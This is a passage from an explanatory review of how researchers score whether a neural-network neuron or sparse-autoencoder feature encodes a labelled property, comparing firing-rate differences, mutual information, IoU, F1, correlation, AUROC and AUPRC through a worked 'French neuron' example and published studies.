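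The best feature, for male characters, scored 0.74, but the layer averages were only 0.22 to 0.27. A random ranking scores roughly the concept's base rate, so 0.22 would be close to chance for a concept that appears in a fifth of the prompts. The fixed threshold of 5.0 also makes it hard to compare layers. Mahran and Simbeck found 4 selective features in the first layer and 147 in the seventh, and concluded that later layers encode more features. But the autoencoders' reconstruction errors also grew about tenfold between those layers without a loss of directional accuracy, which suggests that activations were larger in the seventh layer and so passed 5.0 more easily.

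### Neurons that are nearly always or almost never active

Comparing firing rates can miss a neuron that is nearly always active but has higher activations when the property is present. If a neuron is active on 99% of French inputs and 97% of others, the difference in firing rates is 0.02, even if its average activation is 9 on French inputs and 2 on others. Comparing mean activations would reveal this preference for French.

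Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that sparse-autoencoder features active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B reflect something in the model itself, although researchers have often suspected that such features are training errors. When they removed the directions these features occupy and trained a new autoencoder, almost no such features appeared. Some of the features track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which is relevant at every token. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next word, and their activations look meaningless to a reader. One feature, active on 16% of tokens, mainly affects the model's tendency to produce words beginning with R. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with that letter. Its label comes from its effect on the output, and a search for a property of the input could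 easily miss it.

Neurons that rarely fire cause the opposite problem, because they can get perfect scores by chance. Suppose a neuron fires on one of 10,000 inputs, and that input happens to be French. Its class selectivity index is 1 and its entropy across languages is 0, the best possible values. The difference in firing rates is only 0.01, which correctly shows that the neuron misses nearly all French text.

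Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran over 20 million tokens through the OPT models and found that more than 70% of the neurons in some early layers of the largest model were never active. Voita and colleagues call these neurons "dead" but note that they might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the data. If tokens were independent, zero activations in 20 million tokens would still be compatible with an activation rate of about 150 per billion tokens.

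The same study also makes a convincing claim from firing rates. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to be active at least 95% of the time when one of at most five tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, including one for forms of "school". The first rule sets a minimum for sensitivity and the second for positive predictive value. Because the property is the exact identity of a token, it is also clear which inputs have it.

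### Neurons that go quiet

A neuron that is active on 10% of French inputs and 90% of others has a difference in firing rates of −0.80. It is as informative about French as a neuron with +0.80, but Mahran and Simbeck's second step would discard the pairing of this neuron with French. The class selectivity index would assign the neuron to whichever other language had the highest average activation.

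A negative difference doesn't show that French suppresses the neuron, because French text may just lack the English words that activate it. *What is Missing?* therefore defines an encoded absence causally: adding the concept to an input must lower the activation. Statistics on ReLU outputs can't test this, because the output is zero whether an input strongly suppresses the neuron or merely fails to activate it. The values before the activation function still differ, so the paper recommends searching for inputs that minimize them.

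### Overall frequency as a screen

A neuron's overall firing rate, the share of all inputs on which it is active, helps researchers decide which neurons to study and how. It identifies neurons with too few activations to support any label, and very active ones for which comparing averages will be more informative. But it isn't evidence that a neuron encodes a property, because it is calculated without reference to any property. The French neuron is active on 2% of inputs, and randomly shuffling the language labels would not change that figure.

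Frequency can still rule out some labels. If a neuron is active on 200 of 10,000 inputs and 2,000 inputs have a property, the neuron can be active on at most a tenth of the inputs with that property. If only 10 inputs have the property, at most 5% of the neuron's active inputs can have it. A property that occurs in about 200 inputs passes both checks, even if it is unrelated to the neuron.

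## What does mutual information measure, and what does it miss?

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much, on average, learning a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the property. Unlike a difference in firing rates, it has no sign, so a neuron that goes quiet for a property can score as high as one that fires for it.

### The French neuron in bits

The entropy formula that LAPE applies to firing rates also measures uncertainty about a property $C$, once we put in the probabilities of its possible values. For French, which makes up 1% of the inputs in the earlier table, these are 0.01 and 0.99:

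$$H(C) = -(0.01 \log_2 0.01 + 0.99 \log_2 0.99) = 0.081 \text{ bits}$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The entropy for French is much lower because a guess of "not French" is nearly always right.

Now suppose we learn whether the neuron is active. Of the 200 active inputs, 40% are French, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. Of the 9,800 others, 0.2% are French, which leaves 0.021 bits. The weighted average is 0.02 × 0.971 + 0.98 × 0.021 = 0.040 bits, and the mutual information is the difference:

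$$I(A;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid A) = 0.081 - 0.040 = 0.041 \text{ bits}$$

So the neuron removes about half of the uncertainty on average. But when the neuron is active, we are less certain about the language than before, because "not French" is no longer a safe guess.

### Rare and common properties

*A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) suggests comparing mutual information with the entropy of the property, which is the most information that any neuron could provide about it. A value of 0.041 bits is about half of the 0.081 bits that a perfect French detector would provide. A neuron that is active on two thirds of the inputs with some property and one third of those without it would provide 0.082 bits if the property were present in half of the inputs. Ranking neurons by raw mutual information would therefore put this poor detector above the perfect French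 detector, because French is the rarer property.

The usual remedy is to divide the mutual information by the property's entropy, which gives the fraction of uncertainty about the property that is removed by knowing the neuron's activity. In the next table, the French neuron's firing rates stay fixed (80% on French, 1.2% on other text) and only the share of French text changes.

| Share of inputs that are French | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Fraction removed |
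|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.004 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.566 | 0.57 |

The raw mutual information changes 130-fold even though the neuron behaves identically. The fraction also changes, though much less, so comparisons between datasets still need care.

Mutual information can also be normalised in other ways. Dividing by the entropy of the neuron's activity, 0.141 bits, gives 0.29 instead of 0.50, and dividing by the average of the two entropies gives 0.37. Papers call several of these "normalised mutual information", so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a value.

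### Any relationship counts

Mutual information is zero only if the activation and the property are independent. Ross (2014) points out in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* that it can detect a relationship in the averages, the variances or any other aspect of the distributions. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on half of the French inputs, 4 on the other half, and always 2 on non-French text. The average is 2 for both kinds of text, so the correlation is zero. But the activation identifies French perfectly, so mutual information is at its maximum.

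Because mutual information is so general, it doesn't show what kind of relationship two variables have. Timme and Lapish note that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, we can't tell from that alone whether one excites or inhibits the other.

The score also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The French neuron has 20 misses and 120 false alarms. A neuron that was active on 57 French inputs and nothing else would have 43 misses and no false alarms, but its mutual information would also be 0.041 bits. Every input that activated this second neuron would be French, while most of the inputs that activate the original neuron are not. Anyone who reports mutual information should report the four counts too.

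When the property has many values, such as the class of an image, high mutual information doesn't imply that a neuron specialises in one of them either. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective for individual classes but raised their mutual information with the class.

Mutual information does not show whether the model uses the information, as Morcos and colleagues found in their removal experiments. It did seem to predict some of the damage from removal in the earliest and latest layers of one network. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a similar gap in language models. Ranking neurons by how strongly they fire for a language, rather than by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, changed the conclusion about whether Chinese or English was easier to localise.

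Mutual information also doesn't measure how easy the information is to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of assigning every sentence a unique whole number. The number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as the sentence itself does, but it would be useless without a list of which number stands for which sentence.

### Estimating it from real activations

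The same problem arises with a single neuron if we use its exact activation instead of just "active" or "not active". If all 10,000 activations are different, each value occurs once, either with French or without it. Simple counting would then give every neuron the full 0.081 bits, even those unrelated to French.

The common solution is to sort the activations into bins and count within each bin. Timme and Lapish mostly use bins that hold equal numbers of observations, because outliers don't distort them and they maximise the entropy of the binned variable. Such bins are a bad choice for a neuron that usually outputs zero. With four such bins and ties broken at random, the French neuron's top bin would contain all 200 active inputs and 2,300 inactive ones, and its mutual information would fall from 0.041 to 0.012 bits. Giving zero its own bin avoids this loss.

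Ross found that small bins lead to overestimates of mutual information and large bins to underestimates, with no simple rule for finding the right size. In two artificial datasets of 10,000 points that differed only in the shape of their distributions, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one and about 600 for the other.

Ross's alternative uses distances between activations instead of bins:

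1. Take an input, say a French one, and find its $k$-th closest neighbour in activation among the other French inputs, where $k$ is a small number such as 3.
2. Count the inputs of any language that lie within that distance, and call this $m$.
3. Repeat for every input and average:

$$I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \langle \psi(N_c) \rangle - \langle \psi(m) \rangle$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset, $N_c$ is the number of inputs with the same property value, and the angle brackets denote averages. The digamma function $\psi$ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result has to be divided by 0.693 to give bits. French inputs are 1% of the dataset. If a French input's third-closest French neighbour is its sixth-closest neighbour overall, half of its six closest neighbours are French, so French inputs are very concentrated around that activation and the input contributes about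 5.5 bits. Most inputs aren't French and contribute almost nothing, so the average is small.

In Ross's tests, this method was far more accurate than binning unless the bin size happened to suit the data. But it assumes continuous activations, and thousands of exact zeros violate that assumption. For a ReLU neuron, binning with a separate bin for zero may be safer.

### Why small samples give high values

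A neuron that is unrelated to French will still fire slightly more or less on French inputs in any finite sample. Mutual information can't be negative, so these accidents don't cancel out, and the estimate is too high on average. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, give a standard approximation for the error in an entropy: with $K$ bins and $N$ observations, the estimate is too low by $(K-1)/(2N \ln 2)$ bits. Since mutual information equals $H(A) + H(C) - H(A,C)$, we can apply this to all three entropies. With $R$ activation bins and $S$ property values, the mutual information is too high by about

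$$\frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N \ln 2}$$

For the two-by-two table with 10,000 inputs, this is 0.00007 bits, which is negligible. With 20 bins and 1,000 inputs, it is 0.014 bits, a third of the French neuron's real value. The approximation also assumes that every combination occurs many times, but 1,000 inputs would include only about ten French ones for 20 bins. A refinement in *Noise-invariant representations of sound emerge along the canonical cortical hierarchy* counts only the bins that contain observations.

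Researchers can also estimate the bias by shuffling the property labels and recalculating the mutual information, then subtract this estimate from the original value. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, tested this on simulated mouse neurons that respond to location, using a related index of information. The bias was worst for neurons that fired rarely. Subtraction removed too much, because shuffling spreads a selective neuron's activity over more locations, which creates more bias than the real data had. Even with a full 20-minute session, the corrected values were only 86% of the true values.

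Their improved version scales the shuffled value before subtracting it. Suppose the estimate is 0.058 bits on half the data and 0.050 on all of it, while the shuffled values are 0.020 and 0.010. Doubling the data lowered the real estimate by 0.008 and the shuffled one by 0.010, so the bias in the real estimate is about 0.8 times the shuffled bias. The corrected estimate is 0.050 − 0.8 × 0.010 = 0.042 bits. In the simulations, this method needed less than 11 minutes of data to reach 95% of the true value.

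### When two properties occur together

More data won't help with confounding, where a neuron appears to encode one property because it responds to another that tends to accompany it. Suppose 250 of the 10,000 inputs contain accented letters: all 100 French inputs and 150 in other languages. The neuron is active on 80% of accented text, whatever the language, and never on anything else:

| | Inputs | Neuron active |
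|---|---|---|
| French, accented | 100 | 80 |
| Not French, accented | 150 | 120 |
| Not French, no accents | 9,750 | 0 |

This neuron is active on 80 French inputs and 120 others, like the French neuron in the original table. Its mutual information with French is 0.041 bits, which is half of the uncertainty about whether an input is French, although it doesn't respond to French as such. Its mutual information with accented letters is 0.123 bits, or 73% of their entropy, but a researcher who hadn't labeled the inputs for accents wouldn't discover this.

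Conditional mutual information can separate the two. It is the information that the activation adds about one property when we already know another, $Z$:

$$I(A;C \mid Z) = H(C \mid Z) - H(C \mid A, Z)$$

The neuron fires on 80% of accented text, whether or not it is French, and text without accents is never French. So once we know whether a text has accents, the neuron's activity provides no further information about whether it is French, and the conditional mutual information with French is zero. If we instead know whether the text is French, the activity still provides 0.083 bits of information about accents, which makes "accented letters" the better label.

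Researchers have used the same idea on whole layers. Many words have only one part of speech, so a layer could seem to encode grammar just by encoding the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) defines the "gain" as the information about the property in a layer's output minus the information about it in a baseline, which is a simplified version of that output, such as the word without its context. The paper proves that the gain equals a conditional mutual information. *Conditional probing* estimates a similar quantity by comparing a classifier given only the baseline with one given both the baseline and the layer.

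A correlated property can get undeserved credit in practice. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artifact, so the model couldn't have learned to rely on it. They then added the artifact to test images so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The artifact's score from a separate classifier, trained on the layer's activations, still rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for 18 candidate properties. ICON, which divides the variance of the activations among all the candidates jointly, gave the artifact less than 1% in the last two layers.

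ICON measures linear relationships in whole layers, so its figures aren't directly comparable with mutual information in bits for one neuron. It also assigns any variance that properties share to the strongest contributor. This avoids crediting a property with variance that another explains, but it can miss a weaker property that the layer does encode.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that classifiers recovered known concepts about equally well until the correlation between pairs of concepts in the training data exceeded 0.5. This sounds more reassuring than the previous result, but both can be true, because a method can find the right direction for accented letters and still give French a high score.

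Conditioning works only if the properties sometimes occur separately. If every accented text were French and every French text had accents, both conditional values would be zero, and no statistic could distinguish the two labels. Conditioning also needs more data, because conditioning on one yes-or-no property roughly doubles the bias in the formula above, and conditioning on ten can multiply it by about 1,000.

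Conditioning on the wrong variable can make independent variables dependent. Timme and Lapish describe two independent coins and a third that shows heads if either of the others does. The first two have no mutual information, but they have 0.19 bits when we condition on the third. The model's final answer is a poor choice of $Z$ for the same reason, since it may depend on both the neuron and the property.

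### A search for single-property neurons in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) used mutual information to look for neurons devoted to one property. The paper studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, on records from a hospital emergency department. The model predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two ("critical outcome"), and admission to hospital. The properties were diagnosis codes, such as "transport accidents".

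The study ranks each of the model's 2,304 neurons by its mutual information with a diagnosis and converts the rank $r$ into a surprisal:

$$\text{surprisal} = -\ln\frac{r}{N}$$

The top neuron always has a surprisal of ln 2,304 = 7.74, and a neuron in the middle has 0.69. A neuron's selectivity for a diagnosis is that diagnosis's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all diagnoses, which is different from the class selectivity index. For each task, Knauer and Rodner reported the pair with the best combination of the two scores. The ranks below follow from the surprisals.

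| Task | Diagnosis | Rank | Surprisal | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Congenital malformations | 5 | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death | Transport accidents | 7 | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 1 | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were statistically significant. Knauer and Rodner conclude that some neurons are moderately selective, but that none with a selectivity of 0.73 or less is a true "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds to a single concept.

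The p-values come from a formula for what would happen if neurons and diagnoses were unrelated. Every rank would then be equally likely, so each surprisal would follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. If the surprisals for $C$ diagnoses were also independent of one another, the probability that a given one had a share of at least $s$ would be

$$(1-s)^{C-1}$$

With 20 diagnoses and a share of 0.73, this is 0.27¹⁹, or about 1.6 in 100 billion. To correct for the number of pairs searched, the study multiplies the smaller of the surprisal and selectivity p-values by $2NC$.

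With this correction, surprisal can never be significant. Its smallest possible p-value is $1/N$, for the top-ranked neuron, and multiplying that by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is always above 1. The critical-outcome neuron ranked first of all 2,304 and still had a corrected p-value of 1.00. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides significance. The test therefore doesn't establish that a neuron has much information about its diagnosis. A high rank doesn't establish this either, since some neuron would rank first even if the diagnoses were random.

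The result therefore depends entirely on selectivity, whose p-value assumes independence. The intensive-care neuron's total surprisal was 6.13 / 0.73 = 8.4, which leaves only 2.3 for all the other diagnoses combined. With 20 diagnoses, we would expect about 19 from the formula. The neuron is unusual largely because it ranks so low for the other diagnoses.

That could happen to a neuron with little information about anything. Suppose it has so little that it ranks in the bottom tenth for 19 diagnoses, which together contribute a surprisal of about 1, and its rank for the twentieth is random, perhaps because that diagnosis is too rare for a reliable estimate. Its selectivity will be at least 0.73 whenever it ranks in the top 7% for the twentieth, so the chance of a selectivity that high is 7% rather than 1.6 in 100 billion. Among 2,304 neurons, a few such cases would be unsurprising. Knauer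 and Rodner warn that their test ignores dependencies between layers and between related diagnoses. The intensive-care neuron may still be genuinely selective, but the tiny p-value is weak evidence that it is.

Their follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), fixes much of this. It replaces surprisal with normalised mutual information, so that the strength of the relationship counts. It also replaces the formula with a permutation test that shuffles all the diagnoses together, which preserves the relationships between them. Fewer than 1% of neurons were significantly informative and selective. The best pairs included depressive episodes, heart failure and obesity, but not congenital malformations or transport accidents. The follow-up also used a newer version of TabPFN with twice as many layers, so these results don't on their own refute the earlier labels.

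Selectivity in the follow-up still depends on how many properties the researchers include. A neuron with equal information about every diagnosis would have a selectivity of 1/24, or 0.042, across the 24 broad categories, but only 0.003 across the 354 most specific codes. The significant pairs split into two clusters, with higher selectivity for the broad categories, and Knauer and colleagues attribute the split to this difference in the number of categories.

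## Which scores separate the right label from one too broad or too narrow?

A score for choosing labels has to penalise labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. For a neuron that responds only to French, "text in a Romance language" is too broad and "French recipes" is too narrow. Positive predictive value can't rule out the broad label, because every French input that activates the neuron is also in a Romance language. Sensitivity can't rule out the narrow one, because the neuron may be just as active on recipes as on other French text. Researchers therefore use scores meant to penalise both mistakes.

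### Six scores for the French neuron

In the earlier table, 80 inputs are French and activate the neuron. Another 120 activate it but aren't French, and 20 are French but don't activate it. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the inputs in both groups by the inputs in either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{80}{80 + 120 + 20} = 0.36$$

F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, is

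$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{200 + 100} = 0.53$$

F1 always equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank labels in the same order and there is no need to report both. Neither score counts the 9,780 non-French inputs that don't activate the neuron. Ordinary accuracy counts them as correct, which is the main reason it would be 98.6% here.

The Pearson correlation can compare activations with property marks of 1 and 0. *MedSAE* (2025), for example, uses it to match sparse-autoencoder features with medical findings. If we count the neuron only as active or not, the correlation is

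$$\rho = \frac{80 \times 9{,}780 - 120 \times 20}{\sqrt{200 \times 9{,}800 \times 100 \times 9{,}900}} = 0.56$$

Cosine similarity leaves out one step of the correlation, which is to subtract the average from each list of numbers:

$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}} = \frac{80}{\sqrt{200 \times 100}} = 0.57$$

The remaining two scores depend only on how the activations rank the inputs. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same as CoSy's AUC. It is the probability that a random French input has a higher activation than a random non-French one, with ties counting as half. If each activation is recorded only as "active" or "not active", AUROC is the average of the neuron's sensitivity (0.80) and the share of non-French inputs on which it is inactive (0.988), or 0.89.

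AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is usually computed as average precision, the score that Mahran and Simbeck used to rank concepts. Here the 200 active inputs tie for the highest rank. They contain 80% of the French text, at a positive predictive value of 0.40. Reaching the other 20% means including every input, which lowers the positive predictive value to 0.01. The AUPRC is therefore 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.32. A random ranking would score only 0.01 on AUPRC but 0.5 on AUROC, so this 0.32 can't be compared directly with the AUROC of 0.89.

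### Precision, recall and the direction of prediction

Both ranking scores above treat the activation as a prediction of the property. One can equally treat the property as a prediction of the neuron's activity. AUROC is then 0.70 instead of 0.89 for the same neuron, label and data. It is the average of 0.40, the share of active inputs that are French, and 0.998, the share of inactive inputs that aren't. IoU, F1, correlation and cosine similarity are the same in both directions.

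Papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" depending on this choice of direction. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) treats human annotations as the truth and the neuron as the prediction, so the French neuron would have a precision of 0.40. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes recall as capturing most of the text that activates a feature, which would make 0.40 the neuron's recall. Writing out P(property | active) avoids the ambiguity.

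### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the overlap criterion as a way to label units in image classifiers. They combined five existing collections of images into one, called Broden, with labels for scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. This suits convolutional units, which output a small grid of activations with one number for each region of the image. The method has five steps:

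1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's grid of activations.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the marked area and the concept's area, add these up over all the images, and divide by the total number of pixels in either area.
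5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the marked area and the concept's area are equal in size, an IoU of 0.04 means only about 8% of the marked area is on the concept. This is still far better than chance, since two unrelated areas that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks compared. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, which was their main aim, but calling a unit that barely passes it a "detector" overstates how well the unit matches the concept.

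The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits which concepts can pass. Even if the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger one, IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. A concept that covers more than about 12.5% of the pixels, or less than about 0.02%, therefore can't reach an IoU of 0.04. A unit that responded perfectly to a very common colour could fail for this reason alone.

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters the 15 images that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few concepts simple enough to describe what those units respond to. As with other checks that use only top-activating images, a label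 can pass even if it is far too broad.

Another experiment randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with mixtures of them. Later layers could undo the rotation exactly, so no information was lost. But the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that single units in that network line up with Broden's concepts more than arbitrary directions do.

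The list of concepts limits how good the labels can be. The method labelled one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows", and another "crosswalk" where they had written "horizontal lines". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets the user choose the concepts and their level of detail. For one unit in a bird classifier, it produced one label from whole-bird concepts such as species and colour, another from parts of birds, and a third from both, which had the highest score.

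### Labels made wrong on purpose

We can test whether a score penalises bad labels by damaging a good one. Suppose we make "French" too narrow by deleting half of its marks at random, which leaves 50 marked inputs, 40 of which activate the neuron. Then suppose we make it too broad by adding 100 random non-French inputs, of which only about one will activate the neuron.

| Score | French | Half the marks deleted | 100 random inputs added |
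|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Difference in firing rates | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| AUROC, neuron predicts property | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| AUROC, property predicts neuron | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| IoU | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Correlation | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
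| AUPRC, neuron predicts property | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.029 |

The first five scores each barely change for one of the two bad labels. Positive predictive value even rises slightly when half of the label is wrong. The other six scores fall clearly for both bad labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. For the "pets" neuron described earlier, the IoU scores are 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat", so only the right label gets the maximum score.

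The missing-labels test deletes each mark with a probability of one half, and the extra-labels test adds random marks until there are about twice as many. A measure succeeds on a neuron if the neuron's score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, the measure must succeed on more than 90% of neurons in both tests. This requirement applies both to real neurons from eight settings, including image classifiers and GPT-2, and to simulated neurons that match their labels perfectly.

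Only five of the 18 measures passed: IoU, F1, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. The next table gives the results for real neurons and for a further test on neurons whose correct labels are known.

| Score | Missing labels: score fell | Extra labels: score fell | Known labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, property predicts neuron | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
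| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Sensitivity | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUROC, property predicts neuron | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| AUROC, neuron predicts property | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Positive predictive value | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

Positive predictive value scores 0% by definition because adding marks can only increase the number of active inputs that have the label. Sensitivity falls about half the time in the missing-labels test because a random half of the marked inputs is as likely to have a higher firing rate as a lower one. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, fails both tests because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor have the property, and their order largely determines the score.

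AUPRC has a version for each direction. The reverse version, which Mahran and Simbeck used, was borderline because it failed only for simulated neurons that were active on half of all inputs. It works well for properties as rare as French.

The tests use random sets of inputs, but a realistic wrong label is a meaningful category, such as "animal" instead of "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image classifier using real broader and narrower categories, and the same five measures passed.

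IoU and F1 did worse than their averages on the output neurons of a classifier trained on scenes, where they fell in only 57% of the missing-labels tests. AUPRC fell in 84%. Correlation succeeded on at least 97% of neurons in every setting. The hidden-layer tests favored IoU. Nobody knows the correct labels for those neurons, so the researchers used whichever label had the highest IoU, and damaging that label would be expected to lower the IoU.

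### Why rare properties cause most of the failures

Suppose a neuron matches a property perfectly and the property has base rate $\gamma$. Every score starts at 1. After the label doubles in size, AUROC (with the property predicting the neuron) and F1 are

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2}{3}$$

When a label is so broad that half the inputs it marks are wrong, AUROC drops to 0.944 if the property is present in 10% of inputs, but only to 0.9995 if it is present in 0.1%. AUROC depends on the share of inactive inputs that are wrongly marked, which is tiny when the property is rare. F1 falls by a third however rare the property is.

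The results for real neurons fit this explanation. In the extra-labels test, AUROC fell for over 90% of neurons on a bird dataset where every concept appeared in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 30% of an image classifier's output neurons, most of which had labels that applied to 0.1% of the images.

AUROC has an advantage closely related to this fault. When the neuron is used to predict the property, AUROC, like the difference in firing rates, doesn't depend on the base rate. If French made up half of the inputs, the neuron's AUROC would still be 0.89, while its F1 would rise from 0.53 to 0.88. For the same reason, AUROC is a poor way to choose between a rare property and a part of it. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) gives each neuron of a protein language model the concept with the highest AUROC. This should do little harm when the concepts are broad groups of amino acids, which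 are common, but it could favour labels that are too narrow when the concepts are rare.

Tests with generated images have a different reason to use scores that change little when marks are missing. Their control photographs aren't labelled, and some will show the property. CoSy therefore uses AUROC and the mean activation difference, but labels as narrow as "pug" can score well on these. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same two scores for their main comparison.

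One solution is to add a score with the opposite weakness. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses generated images but also reports the correlation on real ones. Huang and colleagues likewise combined results from generated sentences and existing text in their audit's F1. Oikarinen and colleagues found that the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUROC also passes their tests on simulated neurons, although each version alone fails one of them.

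### How top-and-random samples change the correlation

Correlation passes both tests when the sample is representative. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested it on a top-and-random sample, with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, and it failed the extra-labels test. As with the label "the years 2000 and 2001", wrongly marked inputs can lower the score only if the random inputs include at least one of them. For a neuron that matched its label perfectly before the extra marks, the probability that 25 random inputs include one is 93% if the property has a base rate of 10%, 22% at 1%, and 2.5% at 0.1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 93%, 23% and 3% of trials. A small top-and-random sample will therefore rarely show that a label for a rare property is too broad.

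*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a test that still follows this design, in which a language model uses the label to try to separate ten top-activating excerpts from ten random ones. If a property occurs in 1% of excerpts and its label covers those plus another 1%, there is only about a 10% chance that the ten random excerpts include any that the label wrongly covers.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found another problem with these samples. OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's top-activating excerpts first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere, without using the label. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations, which used the labels.

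Such a simple rule can do well because a correlation over several excerpts has two parts:

$$\rho = \rho_{\text{within}}\sqrt{1-\eta^2}\sqrt{1-\hat\eta^2} + \rho_{\text{between}}\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. The first part rewards predicting which tokens in an excerpt activate the neuron, and the second rewards predicting which excerpts have high average activation. A predictor that assigns every token its excerpt's average real activation scores $\eta$, which was 0.288 for these neurons.

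Chen chose the first-five rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 may be slightly too high. The comparison shows that a score of 0.2 on such a sample isn't evidence for a label unless it beats the scores of rules that ignore the label. It doesn't show that GPT-4 used the order. On ordinary text cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels of 49 sparse-autoencoder features and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This result is much better evidence that the labels contain information about the activations.

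### Neurons with known labels

A measure could give damaged labels lower scores and still score a completely wrong label above the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore tested the measures on neurons whose correct labels are known, such as the output neuron for "goldfish" in an image classifier. They scored every combination of neuron and label, over a million pairs, and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. They summarised each ranking by its AUPRC, which is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for random scores. The last column of the table above gives the AUPRCs averaged over ten settings.

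Correlation did best, with 0.88. The same formula got only 0.66 on a top-and-random sample, so the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice between most of the formulas. Scores that use the exact activations tended to beat those that need a threshold, probably because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every neuron.

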